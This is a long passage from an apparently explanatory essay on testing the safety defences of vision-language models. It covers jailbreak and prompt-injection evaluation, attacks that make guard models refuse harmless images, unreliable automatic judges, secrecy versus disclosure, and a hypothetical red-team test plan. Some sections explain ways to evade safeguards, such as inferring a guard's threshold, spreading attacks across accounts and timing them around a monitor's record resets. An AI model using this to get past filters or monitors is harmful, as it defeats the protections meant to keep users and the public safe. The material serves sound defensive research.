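Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may resist typical attacks better, but say that most models still produce harmful output when someone tries hard enough. Their subtitle seems too pessimistic, at least about prompt injection, which Claude Opus 5 resisted better than its predecessor. Progress is easier to measure there because a planted instruction is usually meant to trigger a particular action, and testers can check whether the model took it.

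### Why researchers limited perturbations

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label, so the picture must have a right label that the attacker has not changed. If someone replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, the classifier's answer changes from "cat" to "dog", but both answers are correct. Researchers ruled out such cases by requiring the altered picture x′ to stay close to the original x:

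|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

A common choice for ε is 8/255, about 3% of the range of pixel values. A picture of a cat changed this little still shows a cat, so testers can count any other label as an error without having a person check the picture.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found limits of this kind in well over fifty papers and thought they had little to do with security. These limits are a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel barely changes how it looks but can change many pixel values by far more than ε. Real attackers also have easier options. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down.

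Gilmer and colleagues proposed a scale of limits based on what an attacker needs. The table adds a VLM example for each.

| What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | VLM example |
|---|---|---|
| A given picture with changes that nobody can detect | They found no convincing one | A standard laboratory test of perturbations |
| A given picture with any changes that preserve its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match | A particular product photograph that must stay recognisable |
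| Anything that looks ordinary | A disguise that must not alarm security guards | An image planted on a web page |
| Anything with the required content | Spam or malware | A prohibited picture that must get past a filter |
| Anything at all | A mask for unlocking a stolen phone | A user's jailbreak |

When a user wants forbidden instructions, the attack succeeds if the model's answer is harmful, whatever the image looks like. The image does not have to resemble an original, so there is no reason to limit how much it can be altered. It can be random noise, a page of typed text or an unaltered photograph. FigStep, for example, uses images of typed requests, without any perturbation.

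Results under the old limit therefore cover only a small part of what a jailbreaker can do. For example, a proof that changes of up to 8/255 never alter a guard model's decision would not cover a new image of typed text. Small perturbations are still useful in a test, because a real user could upload an image that contains them. Rando and colleagues wrote that robustness within the limit was necessary for security but not sufficient.

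### When an innocent user carries the image

Limits on the image matter again when a third party makes it and relies on someone else to upload it. People are unlikely to download and reuse a picture that looks like noise. But they usually haven't seen the original, so the altered picture doesn't have to match it as long as it looks ordinary.

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, studied an attack that makes guard models reject harmless images. In their scenario, a company that wants to disrupt a rival's service publishes altered photographs of everyday scenes. People download them and use them in ordinary requests, which the rival's guard model blocks. The attacker has white-box access to the guard, which is realistic when its weights are public, but doesn't know what users will ask.

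The team took 100 photographs from each of two collections and changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 or 16/255. They then tested each photograph with ten realistic requests that the attacker had not seen, such as editing the background or reading a sign. Llama Guard 3 Vision wrongly rejected between 78% and 84% of the altered images, depending on the collection and the size of the changes. The four guard models tested had rejection rates between 70% and 86%. They rejected almost none of the unaltered photographs, but the team had screened the images and requests in advance to remove false refusals.

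The attacker could also choose the reason for the rejection. Two of the guards assigned 77% to 81% of the altered images to the attacker's chosen category, such as violent crime or sexual content. If a service penalises repeated violations, an innocent customer could lose their account for submitting harmless images, such as a picture of a van.

Shi and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible. They support this with sample pictures and a perceptual distance score, which is 0 for identical images. Their altered images averaged 0.21 with the smaller changes and 0.31 with the larger ones. These scores don't prove that the changes are imperceptible, but a user without the original may have little reason to suspect a slightly grainy photograph.

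Attack images made for one guard worked on another less than 4% of the time, so the attacker has to know which guard a service uses. Ordinary image processing reduced the success rate against Llama Guard 3 Vision a little, from 78% to 71% with JPEG compression and to 61% with smoothing. The images had not been adapted to the processing.

Gilmer and colleagues would ask whether anyone would bother to carry out this attack. One blocked holiday photograph is a small nuisance, and a saboteur may have easier ways to annoy a rival's customers. The attack would be more worrying for an image that thousands of people reuse, such as a company's standard form or the official picture of a product.

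### An attacker for each direction of error

Developers usually measure false refusals on harmless requests that nobody has tampered with. Shi and colleagues' results show that this is not enough, because a guard that rejects almost no ordinary photographs may reject four in five that an attacker has altered. The usual false refusal rate is an average over a fixed collection, so it has the same weakness as a static attack success rate. A full test needs one attacker who tries to get a harmful answer and another who tries to make the defence reject a harmless request.

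These two attackers need different rules. The jailbreaker can submit anything, but the second attacker has to keep the image harmless. If they pasted a torture scene into a holiday photograph, the guard would be right to reject it. Struppek's team faced a similar requirement in their attack on Apple's NeuralHash.

Testing only against jailbreaks, or only against attacks that cause false refusals, can lead an operator to a bad design. Suppose a service runs two guard models and blocks a request if either one flags it. A jailbreaker has to get past both, so an operator who tested only against jailbreaks would see no drawback. But someone who wants to cause false refusals has to trigger only one guard, so images that fool that guard 80% of the time would cause at least 80% of requests to fail. If the service instead blocks only what both guards flag, the same images would cause false refusals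 less than 4% of the time, assuming they transfer between guards as poorly as Shi and colleagues' did. However, a jailbreaker would then need to fool only one guard.

The definition of a broken cipher covers only what people without the key can learn. It has no such second direction, because the intended recipient can always use the key to read the message.

### Judges that make mistakes

Even with clear rules for both attackers, a judge still has to decide which answers are harmful. Guo's team found that judges often disagreed about VLM answers, and newer judges still disagree about text answers. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), eight models followed the same instructions to label the same 900 answers to jailbreak attempts. The share each model counted as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%.

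On 900 answers from another model, one judge labelled none as compliant, yet it agreed with a reference judge on 78% of the labels. Most of the answers were refusals, which both judges recognised, so agreement was high even though the judge missed every successful attack. The three smallest judges caused most of the spread in compliance rates. They tended to label harmful answers as evasive if the information was presented as fiction or history. Without those judges, the highest rate was still about twice the lowest on the first set of answers. People who labelled a sample from each set found more compliance than the reference judge did, 27% compared with 17% in one and 28% compared with 15% in the other.

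Automatic judges also flag harmless answers as harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people reviewed 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and rated only 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22%. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these answers. These results make judges look worse than they would on a complete set of answers, because the study left out everything the first judge had marked safe, including plain refusals. But the flagged answers are the ones a test would report as successful attacks.

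Adaptive attacks make these false successes more common. An attacker who keeps trying until the judge flags an answer is also searching for the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success, even if the defence never fails. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that tries many random variations of a request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after correction for the judge's errors. High success rates from long automated searches are therefore hard to trust unless people have read the supposedly harmful answers.

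Attackers can also make a judge miss harmful answers. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the style of answers could raise a judge's miss rate for harmful ones by up to 24 percentage points. When they altered the answers to fool the judges, some judges classified every harmful answer as safe. A guard model that checks answers can have the same weakness, so the judge may also miss a jailbreak that gets past the guard.

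### Judges that resemble the filter

Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers, and a filter blocks 80 of them. An independent judge that detects 80% of harmful answers would find about 16 of the remaining 20. If the tester uses the filter itself as the judge, it will find none, because it has already classified those 20 as safe. The filter gets a perfect score although a fifth of the harmful answers reached the user. Rando and colleagues warn that using a judge similar to the filter is enough to distort the result.

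Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) demonstrated this in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, using DecodingTrust, a benchmark that measures toxicity with a classifier called Perspective API. Five language models had toxicity rates between 32% and 92%. When the team filtered the models' answers with Perspective API, all five rates fell to 0%, and the models' scores on a reading test did not change. This solved the problem by the benchmark's measure, but the filter would still have let through any toxic text that Perspective API fails to recognise.

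The judge from another benchmark, HarmBench, was a much worse filter. It rejected 64% of one model's answers on the reading test, although the questions and answers were ordinary. A judge that makes this mistake in a jailbreak test could count harmless answers as successful attacks.

VLM researchers could easily run into this circularity, because some use Llama Guard models as judges and others test them as defences. Cui's team avoided the most obvious problem by using other models to judge its tests of Llama Guard 4, but different judges may still make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously but were wrong according to the human labels.

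### Harms that a program can check

A test can avoid the problem of judges by using a harm so narrow that nobody can dispute whether it occurred. Kim and colleagues defined an answer as unsafe if it contained the word "purple" and safe otherwise. They trained three small language models to avoid the word, and with the better of two training methods, none of the models used it on any ordinary test question. White-box attackers then made all three use the word more than 96% of the time.

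The team retrained the models with examples of the attacks included. The models now resisted every new attack that the team had designed against their earlier versions. But when the attackers adapted to the retrained models, they again succeeded more than 91% of the time. Three defences that processed the input before it reached the model also failed against adaptive attacks. None of them stopped more than 37.5% of attempts.

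The defences failed even though the judge in these experiments could not be wrong, so lenient judging can't be the only reason adaptive attacks look successful. If developers can't train a model to withhold one word from a white-box attacker, similar training seems unlikely to make it reliably withhold a whole field of dangerous knowledge. A simple output filter that searches for "purple" does solve the one-word problem, much as ordinary program code protected specified secrets in the prompt injection experiments.

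Testers can also check a model's actions. For example, a program can check the log of a simulated email account to see whether a planted image made the model send a message. AgentDojo measures text-based attacks this way. Rando and colleagues welcome such tests, but note that new tasks take a lot of work to add and that the environments are still simulations. The action must also be wrong regardless of what the user wanted, because otherwise testers still have to judge the user's intentions.

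Passing a narrow test is much weaker evidence than failing one. When Kim and colleagues asked one of their trained models what colour red and blue make, it described a colour between the two. The answer counts as safe because it avoids the word "purple", even though it tells the user most of what they wanted to know. A cipher has the same flaw if it hides every digit of a salary but reveals whether the salary is above $100,000.

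The same gap weakens an argument that Rando and colleagues discuss. Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than classifier errors, because a model should never give certain answers in any context. But a user can divide a dangerous question into several harmless-looking ones and combine the answers. No single answer would contain the fact the test checks for.

A developer who knows which fact or word a test uses can also protect that one and little else. A test that forbids a word to everyone leaves out the hardest part of a safety defence's job, which is handling requests like the question about bleach, where the right response depends on what the photograph shows and what the user means to do.

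## What a safety filter can keep secret

Applying Kerckhoffs's principle to a VLM requires deciding which part of the safety defence counts as the key. Keeping the weights private makes attacks harder, since image jailbreaks transfer poorly between VLMs, but that alone does not make the weights the key.

Between them, Kerckhoffs and Carlini et al. require a key to be small, easy to replace and hard to infer from the system's output. Athalye et al. list things a defender might withhold, including the model's architecture, its weights, the training method and data, and any random choices made while it runs. They think a convincing threat model should still give the attacker the architecture, the training method and the ability to query the model.

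### Five candidates for the key

| Candidate | Small? | Cheap to replace? | Hard to infer from answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | No | Yes, but attackers can often manage without them |
| Decision threshold | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hidden prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| List of banned topics | Yes | No | No |
| Fresh random changes to each image | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A safety filter's weights are far too large to work like a cryptographic key. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested ShieldGemma, a guard model with public weights that Google built from a language model with 9 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 18 gigabytes, about a billion times as much as a 128-bit key. Retraining replaces the weights, but similar training tends to leave similar weaknesses, as Carlini and Wagner found with an image detector. Developers of open guard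 models such as ShieldGemma and Llama Guard can't make the published weights secret again, because anyone may have kept a copy.

An operator can change the decision threshold in seconds. But an attacker with a copy of the guard can calculate its score for any request, so each decision to block or allow narrows the range where the threshold could be. Seven well-chosen requests are enough to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.01. Moving the threshold doesn't help much either. If a threshold below 0.4 would cause too many false refusals, a harmful request that scores 0.3 gets through at any threshold the operator can accept.

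A hidden system prompt is also short and easy to rewrite. However, the model may repeat it to a user, just as models revealed other secrets in the prompt injection experiments described earlier. Ordinary code can block answers that quote the prompt, but users can still work out its rules from what the model refuses. Rewording the prompt would not change those rules or most of the refusals.

Operators can't replace the list of banned topics once attackers discover it, because the topics depend on which answers would cause harm. A company still has to ban instructions for nerve gas after people learn that it bans them. The list is also easy to infer. The prompt-based defence by Ren and colleagues used 45 categories, which someone could probe with a few dozen plain questions.

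Fresh random changes to each image meet all three criteria. If software crops every upload at random, for example, a few numbers describe the crop, the next image gets a new one with no extra work, and earlier crops don't help an attacker predict it. But the crop isn't a key, because an attacker may succeed without knowing it. One guess at a 128-bit key has about a 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of being right, whereas an attack image might still work after one random crop in ten.

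### Image classifiers with a literal key

Some researchers have tried to give image classifiers a real key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes transforming each image with a secret key before classifying it, and assumes that the attacker knows everything else. The key has to contain at least as much randomness as the image. An uncompressed colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 1.2 million bits, so the key could be thousands of times longer than a cipher's. The paper also acknowledges that an attacker who sees the transformed images can easily discover the key.

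In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), the operator has to retrain the classifier to change the key, whereas a cipher's user only has to pick another number. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) reports that adaptive attacks can get past an earlier key-based defence, which was also hard to train on large image collections.

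*Sitatapatra* (2019) gives each copy of a classifier its own key so that attack images made for one copy don't work on another. Anyone who can query a copy can still develop attacks against it. Separate keys could stop a jailbreak developed on one customer's private system from working on everyone else's, but they would do little for a public service where all users query the same model.

### What randomness adds

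Randomness can help an attacker who is willing to retry. If a filter crops images at random and catches a particular attack image 90% of the time, an attacker who submits it 22 times has about a 90% chance of getting it through at least once. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor. A classifier that reuses the same random numbers gives the same image the same answer every time, so resubmitting it doesn't help.

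An operator could choose the crop by combining a secret number with the file's contents, so that identical files always get the same crop. The secret number would meet all three criteria for a key. But the attacker could get a new crop by changing a single pixel, and so could keep trying.

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether unpredictability helps against white-box attackers by fixing the random numbers in three defences for small photographs. One defence adds noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. With about five or more copies, the fixed and random versions were equally robust, so the protection came from averaging. A second defence, which adds noise and then refines the image, also did about as well with fixed noise.

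The third defence, DiffPure, cleans images with an image generator. Under attack, it kept 88% accuracy when it used fresh noise but only 67% when it used one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and using three worked as well as fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues emphasise how much robustness survived without randomness, but the drop of 21 percentage points with one fixed pattern is still substantial.

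*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) found that adaptive attacks defeated three randomised image defences, although more randomness made the attacks harder to carry out. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) found similar results for VLMs. Random resizing, padding and rotation gave limited protection, and no defence stopped the attack completely. JPEG compression, which involves no randomness, weakened the attack more consistently. The most effective defence in most settings combined a model's answers to many randomly masked copies of the image, which again suggests that averaging matters more than unpredictability.

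### Guarantees that need no secret

Averaging can even provide a mathematical guarantee. In randomised smoothing, software adds random noise to many copies of an image and a classifier votes on them. A small change to the original barely affects the collection of noisy copies, so it can shift the vote only by a limited amount. If the classifier flags a share p of the copies, and the noise has standard deviation σ, a change of size r cannot push the flagged share below

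Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With p = 90% and both σ and r equal to 0.5, at least 61% of the copies are still flagged, enough for a majority. This holds even if the attacker knows the model, the noise distribution and the formula, so it satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle without any key.

The guarantee covers very small changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.5 lets an attacker shift about 16,000 of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 image by 1/255 each.

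Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, applied the method to a VLM's refusals by having a second model judge whether each answer was harmful. They guaranteed only that, with the user's text fixed, small changes to the image would not turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Using 100 noisy copies of the image took 2.8 seconds on four graphics processors, and the guarantee covered changes about half as large as it did with 10,000 copies.

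The proof assumes that the judge mislabels harmful and harmless answers equally often, which real judges may not do. Suppose 60% of the answers are harmful, and a judge misses 40% of those but never flags a harmless answer. The judge would call 64% of the answers harmless, and the method could certify the model as safe although most of its answers were harmful.

In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the guarantee to changes in image and text together. They showed that separate guarantees for each cannot simply be combined, because an attacker may stay within both limits and still change the joint decision. They tested LlavaGuard on memes whose picture and caption were each harmless alone. When the attacker could add three tokens and change the image by 0.5, the method guaranteed the correct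 decision in 38% of cases. With five or more added tokens, it guaranteed almost nothing.

Checking each request with 10,000 noisy copies took about 500 seconds on a high-end processor. The filter also blocks a request if it estimates that more than about one noisy copy in 22,000 looks unsafe. This low threshold makes harmful requests easier to certify, but the filter would also refuse a harmless request if even that small a share of its copies looked unsafe. Jain and colleagues add that nobody can yet certify a complete VLM, including how it combines image and text, writes its answer and follows instructions.

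### Defences that watch for repeated queries

Operators can also combine randomness with a monitor that detects near-identical queries, like the one Eykholt and colleagues tested. Developers of several newer monitors reported that the strongest existing adaptive attack never succeeded against them.

In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues retested three of these monitors on image classifiers. One failed when the researchers measured image changes differently, and a standard attack then had success rates above 99% on small photographs. The most resistant monitor, AdvQDet, usually detected an attack within three queries. The researchers tested it with a new adaptive attack designed to make related queries look unrelated. The table shows how often this adaptive attack succeeded across 200 images, with and without random cropping.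 Each run allowed 700 queries per image.

| Runs completed | Largest change to a pixel value | AdvQDet alone | AdvQDet with random cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 5% | 34.5% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 5% | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 16 | 7% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| 22 | 9% | 75.5% | 49.0% |

Ali and colleagues report that cropping reduces attack success by up to 26.5%. The rate fell from 75.5% to 49.0%, which is a drop of 26.5 percentage points, or about a third of the successful attacks. In the last two rows, the attacker could make larger changes as well as more runs, so those rows don't show the effect of persistence alone. Within the 5% limit that AdvQDet's developers had used, the attack's success rate was 39% without cropping and 21.5% with it.

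Cropping helped partly by making the attacker's queries easier to recognise. In the first run, the share of queries that the monitor flagged rose from 41% to 56%. The attacker could recover some of the loss by raising the budget from 700 to 5,000 queries and adjusting the attack, which increased the success rate in a single run from 11% to 17%.

The repeated runs matter because a monitor can't keep every record. Another of the three, QPA, clears its records every 24 hours, and its developers estimated that an attack would take 333 days on average. Ali and colleagues fooled the classifier QPA protected on 67.5% of images in five runs, within the 5% limit. An attacker who made one run between resets would need five days. An attacker can also spread the work across several accounts if the monitor keeps separate records for each.

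A filter that keeps a record of more images is more likely to raise false alarms. AdvQDet wrongly flagged 99.5% of one set of photographs of German 80 km/h signs because they resembled pictures of other signs. A stricter definition of similarity reduced this to 73%. On a VLM service, an accountant who uploads hundreds of copies of the same form might look like an attacker.

These experiments used classifiers that return numerical scores, which make it easy for an attacker to measure progress. A VLM that returns only text gives less precise feedback, so the success rates may not apply to it.

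### Secrecy as one layer of protection

In Ali and colleagues' tests, the attacker could continue after the monitor flagged a query, but a real operator could close the account. With 41% of queries flagged, a first run of 700 queries against AdvQDet would set off about 280 alarms for a single image. If the operator closed each account after ten alarms, the attacker would need about 28 accounts. The same attack on QPA set off alarms on under 3% of queries, so two accounts would be enough. A monitor that fails as a filter may therefore still be useful as an alarm, depending on how often it flags the attacker's queries.

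Secrecy makes such an alarm more useful because it forces attackers to experiment on the live service. Suppose that developing an attack takes 2,000 attempts, the monitor flags half of them, and the operator closes an account after 20 flags. An attacker who can only use the service would go through about 50 accounts. An attacker with a copy of the filter could do most of the work on a private computer, where the operator can't see it, and might need only one account. Rate limits add to the difference by slowing the live attempts.

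Keeping a filter's details secret doesn't prevent a determined attacker from succeeding. In February 2026, researchers reported beating leading companies' undisclosed safeguards using only block-or-allow feedback, though they set off many flags. Monitoring many queries together could help detect that kind of attack while it is being developed. McKenzie and colleagues found that attacks developed on a stand-in for a set of text filters, without querying the real filters, succeeded on 33% of harmful requests to the real ones. Monitoring the real filters could not have detected that development work, because it all took place on the stand-in.

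An operator can reasonably keep a filter's details private and count the extra effort this demands of attackers as a benefit. How much it helps depends on whether the operator links accounts, limits attempts and acts on alarms. The search attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence, which shows how little secrecy may achieve when an attacker can try freely. Linking accounts, limiting attempts and acting on alarms do nothing once someone has downloaded a model with public weights.

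### What an attacker gains from disclosure

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much it helps an attacker to know only whether an image classifier has any defence against perturbations. They tested nine attacks on 181 classifiers, 89 of which had a defence. The attackers built images using their own model and relied on the attacks transferring to the target classifier.

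Attackers benefit from knowing whether a target is defended. On small photographs, attacks built on an undefended model increased a defended target's error rate by an average of 2.5 percentage points, while attacks built on a defended model increased it by 8.1 points. Against undefended targets, attacks built on an undefended model worked better, increasing the error rate by 71.4 points, compared with 19.3 points for attacks built on a defended model.

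Fenaux and colleagues then compared a game in which both sides choose at the same time with one in which the attacker learns the defender's choice first. For individual attacks, the attacker gained an average of only 0.46 percentage points from knowing the defender's choice on small photographs and 0.33 on larger ones. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the gain fell to zero on small photographs and 0.18 points on larger ones.

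The averages for small photographs help explain why the gain is so small. Defending the classifier lowers its error rate whichever model the attacker uses, so a sensible attacker will assume it is defended without being told. Fenaux and colleagues are right that transparency can weaken security, but in this experiment the loss was much smaller than the benefit of having a defence. The experiment didn't measure the loss from revealing which defence an operator uses or how it works.

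Hall, Mundahl and Park, in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, mostly favour transparency but identify several ways AI differs from other secured systems. Engineers can usually publish a program without publishing the private data it handles, but a trained model's behaviour depends on its training data, so a full description might expose personal information. It can also be unclear who should be told about a flaw first. If a model outputs data it memorised, for example, that could be the model's developer, the data's owner or the people the data describes.

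Hall and colleagues' most relevant point for safety filters is about measures that people can game. A filter measures something simpler than harm, so publishing the measure makes it easier for harmful content to pass. Hall and colleagues know of no good analogue in security research for a system that becomes less useful when its details are public. Spam filters come close, however, and the record of spam filtering suggests that hiding the measure helps only until attackers have learned enough from the filter's decisions.

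### Who finds a flaw first

Disclosure also affects who looks for flaws. In the game that Park and Park use to model this, good hackers report flaws and bad hackers exploit or sell them. Examining an open system costs nothing, and examining a closed one costs k. Bad hackers expect larger rewards, but skill has the same distribution in both groups. If several hackers examine the same system, the probability that hacker i finds a flaw first is

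w(sᵢ) / ∑ⱼ w(sⱼ)

where sᵢ is the hacker's skill and w is a weight that increases with skill. If two hackers have weights of 3 and 1, the first has a 75% chance of winning.

A closed system may appeal to hackers because fewer people examine it. Suppose that choosing it raises a hacker's chance of being first to find a flaw by 30 percentage points and costs 10. The better chance is worth 30 to a bad hacker who would earn 100 from the flaw, but only 6 to a good hacker who would earn 20. Only the bad hacker gains more than the cost, so the closed system attracts a larger share of bad hackers.

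In the simplest version, with two hackers and two systems, Park and Park prove that a flaw found in the closed system is more likely to have been found by a bad hacker than a flaw found in the open system. The proof requires the bad hacker's reward to be at least twice the cost of examining the closed system. If examination costs more than half the reward, hackers may have no incentive to do it, and secrecy may work. In the larger versions, the number of hackers is random and their rewards vary. With enough hackers, a bad hacker is also more likely overall to find a flaw first in a closed system than in an open one, provided that very large rewards are sufficiently more common among bad hackers than good ones.

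The assumption that open systems cost nothing to examine doesn't fit a large VLM very well, because a thorough white-box attack needs expensive processors. Park and Park say their results hold if examination is free for even a small fraction of good hackers, such as people who find flaws by accident. The results don't automatically extend to a case where examination costs everyone something, although Park and Park expect open systems to remain safer in practice.

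### When nobody can fix the flaw

Park and Park judge security by who finds a flaw first, and assume that good hackers report flaws to get them fixed. Their model does not cover what happens after a flaw is found. Developers of ordinary software can often correct the faulty code and send users an update, but a weakness in a trained model may be spread across billions of weights, with no faulty line of code to correct.

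Hall and colleagues mention in passing the AI researcher Sam Marks's suggestion that AI might be more like biosecurity, where vulnerabilities are also hard to fix. The experiments by Kim and colleagues are better evidence, because their retrained models still failed against newly adapted attacks. Developers may be able to fix a particular jailbreak without fixing the underlying weakness.

A simple extension of the model shows why this matters. Let b be the probability that a bad hacker finds a flaw first, g the probability that a good one does, and f the share of reported flaws that developers fix in time. If someone eventually exploits every reported flaw that stays unfixed, then

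probability of harm = b + g(1 − f)

Suppose that in an open system, good hackers find a flaw first 70% of the time and bad hackers 30%. Suppose also that in a closed system, good hackers find it first 32% of the time, bad hackers 48%, and nobody finds it the remaining 20%.

| Reported flaws fixed in time | Harm, open system | Harm, closed system |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 48% |
| Half | 65% | 64% |
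| A fifth | 86% | 74% |

With these invented figures, the open system is safer only if developers fix more than about 53% of reported flaws. Below that share, the closed system is safer because its flaw has a 20% chance of staying hidden. If someone always found the flaw in both systems, the open one would never do worse, and its advantage would be proportional to the share of reported flaws fixed.

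Park and Park note that AI tools now find software flaws faster than people can fix them, creating a growing backlog. They argue that this would strengthen their result, because good hackers gain less from reporting a flaw that stays unfixed and so have less reason to look. That may be true of who finds flaws first, but slow repairs also mean that good hackers prevent less harm with each flaw they find.

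A report of an attack can still be useful when developers can't repair the model. The operator of a private service can add another filter, disable image uploads for some uses or watch for the attack. A developer that has not yet released a model's weights can withhold them. After release, the developer can publish a better version but can't make anyone stop using the old one. The case for letting outsiders examine a guard model is therefore strongest before its weights become public, when their findings can still change what the developer releases.

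## How a test to this standard would be run

Suppose a company is about to launch a service that answers questions about photographs of household products. Its VLM has had refusal training. A guard model checks each image and question together before the VLM answers, then checks the answer alongside them. The company keeps both models' weights private, though it built the guard from a public model. It wants to know how well the service would withstand attacks by customers who have studied its defences. The company and all the figures for its test are hypothetical.

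### A claim that testers could disprove

Before the test begins, the company could replace the claim "our service is safe" with two limits:

1. A customer who knows the design and works for up to 40 hours will get useful answers to no more than 5 of 100 listed requests for help with making poisons or toxic gases.
2. The service will refuse no more than 5% of harmless requests that closely resemble those on the list.

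Specialists in poisoning would write the list and agree in advance how helpful an answer must be to count. The company could cap the number of requests or accounts in the test, but only if the live service enforces the same cap.

The first limit covers only customers who want forbidden instructions. Someone who plants text on a product label, or alters a product photograph so that the guard rejects it, has a different goal and different access. The company would need a separate claim for each of these attackers.

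### What the testers know

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the testers get everything except secrets that the company can replace cheaply and attackers can't infer. For this service, the division might look like this:

| Information | Do testers get it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How both defences work and how the company trained them | Yes | Attackers may learn or infer it |
| Categories that the guard blocks | Yes | A few dozen questions would reveal them |
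| Image sizes and compression settings | Yes | They determine what each model receives |
| Name of the public model behind the guard | Yes | Attackers could rehearse on it |
| Weights of both models | Only in a separate white-box test | Customers lack them, but they could leak |
| Fresh random numbers for each upload | No | Old ones don't help to predict the next |

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a similar test for a hypothetical AI assistant. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Half of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. The team wants testers to know at least as much about the safeguards as attackers will. For instance, if a company plans to describe its guard publicly at launch,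 the testers need that description beforehand.

The company should report the white-box result separately. Image jailbreaks transfer poorly between models, so this result probably overstates what an ordinary customer could do, but it shows how much a leak of the weights would matter.

### Each layer alone, then the whole service

The testers first attack the VLM with the guard switched off, then the guard alone, and finally the complete service through the ordinary upload page. They need the final attack because the first two results don't determine how many requests would get past both layers. Suppose their best attacks get 20 of the 100 requests past the refusal training and 10 past the guard. If the layers fail independently, multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 2 requests getting past both. As many as 10 could get through if the guard misses only requests that the VLM also answers,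 and none would if the two layers fail on entirely different requests.

The separate tests are still worth running because they show which layer provides the protection. If the VLM refuses few harmful requests on its own, the company knows that a bad update to the guard could leave the service almost undefended.

Account bans need different treatment, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues propose telling testers when the service would have banned them and adding a penalty to their recorded time for each ban. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If the penalty is 2 hours, a tester who succeeds after 10 hours and six would-be bans is recorded at 22 hours. Experts then adjust the penalty for methods that testers can't legally use, such as stolen identities.

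### Time to redesign the attack

On the first day, the testers run published attacks unchanged to get a static score. They spend the rest of the time studying what failed and building attacks for the service being tested. Carlini and Wagner defeated the most resistant detector they studied only after redesigning their first adaptive attack, so a test that stops after one adaptive attack could miss a serious weakness.

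If the company changes a defence during the test, the testers need time to attack the new version. The company also must not train the guard on the testers' attacks and then report how well it blocks them. Clymer and colleagues allow this training only through the routine patching that the live service would also use.

Automated search works well for adjusting pixels and trying thousands of variations. People are more likely to think of a new way to split a request between a picture and a question, or across several messages. The hypothetical company should use both, as Nasr and colleagues did.

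The test also has to give testers an incentive to succeed. Clymer and colleagues propose paying contractors a wage plus a bonus for getting past the safeguards, and paying members of the public only when they succeed. They warn against using testers who own shares in the company, because a successful attack could delay a profitable launch.

To account for users who split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts, the scoring rule lets testers combine extracts from any number of answers into one submission. A grader scores it from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Testers see the grade and can resubmit after a short wait, so their task is easier than that of a real attacker, who gets no grade and may not notice that a recipe is wrong. Automatic judges make mistakes on such material, so people should read every answer that counts as a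 success.

### Harmless requests built from the same parts

For each harmful request, the company writes four harmless ones. Two reuse the picture with a different question, and two reuse the question with a different picture. A photograph of drain cleaner might appear once with a question about poisoning someone and once with a question about safe storage, so a guard can't pass the test just by blocking the picture.

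With 100 harmful requests, this gives 400 harmless ones. If the service refuses 10 of them, the false refusal rate is 2.5%, with a margin of error from roughly 1.4% to 4.5%. That supports the claim that the service meets the company's 5% limit for requests of this kind. But the margin assumes that the 400 results are independent, and requests that share a picture may be refused together. If all 10 refusals involved drain cleaner, customers who ask about drain cleaner would be refused much more often than 2.5% of the time.

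The company has to use the same guard threshold here as in the attack tests. In their NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring such competing properties together and plotting one against the other. If a new version blocks more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests, the company has to decide which change matters more.

### What 300 failed attacks establish

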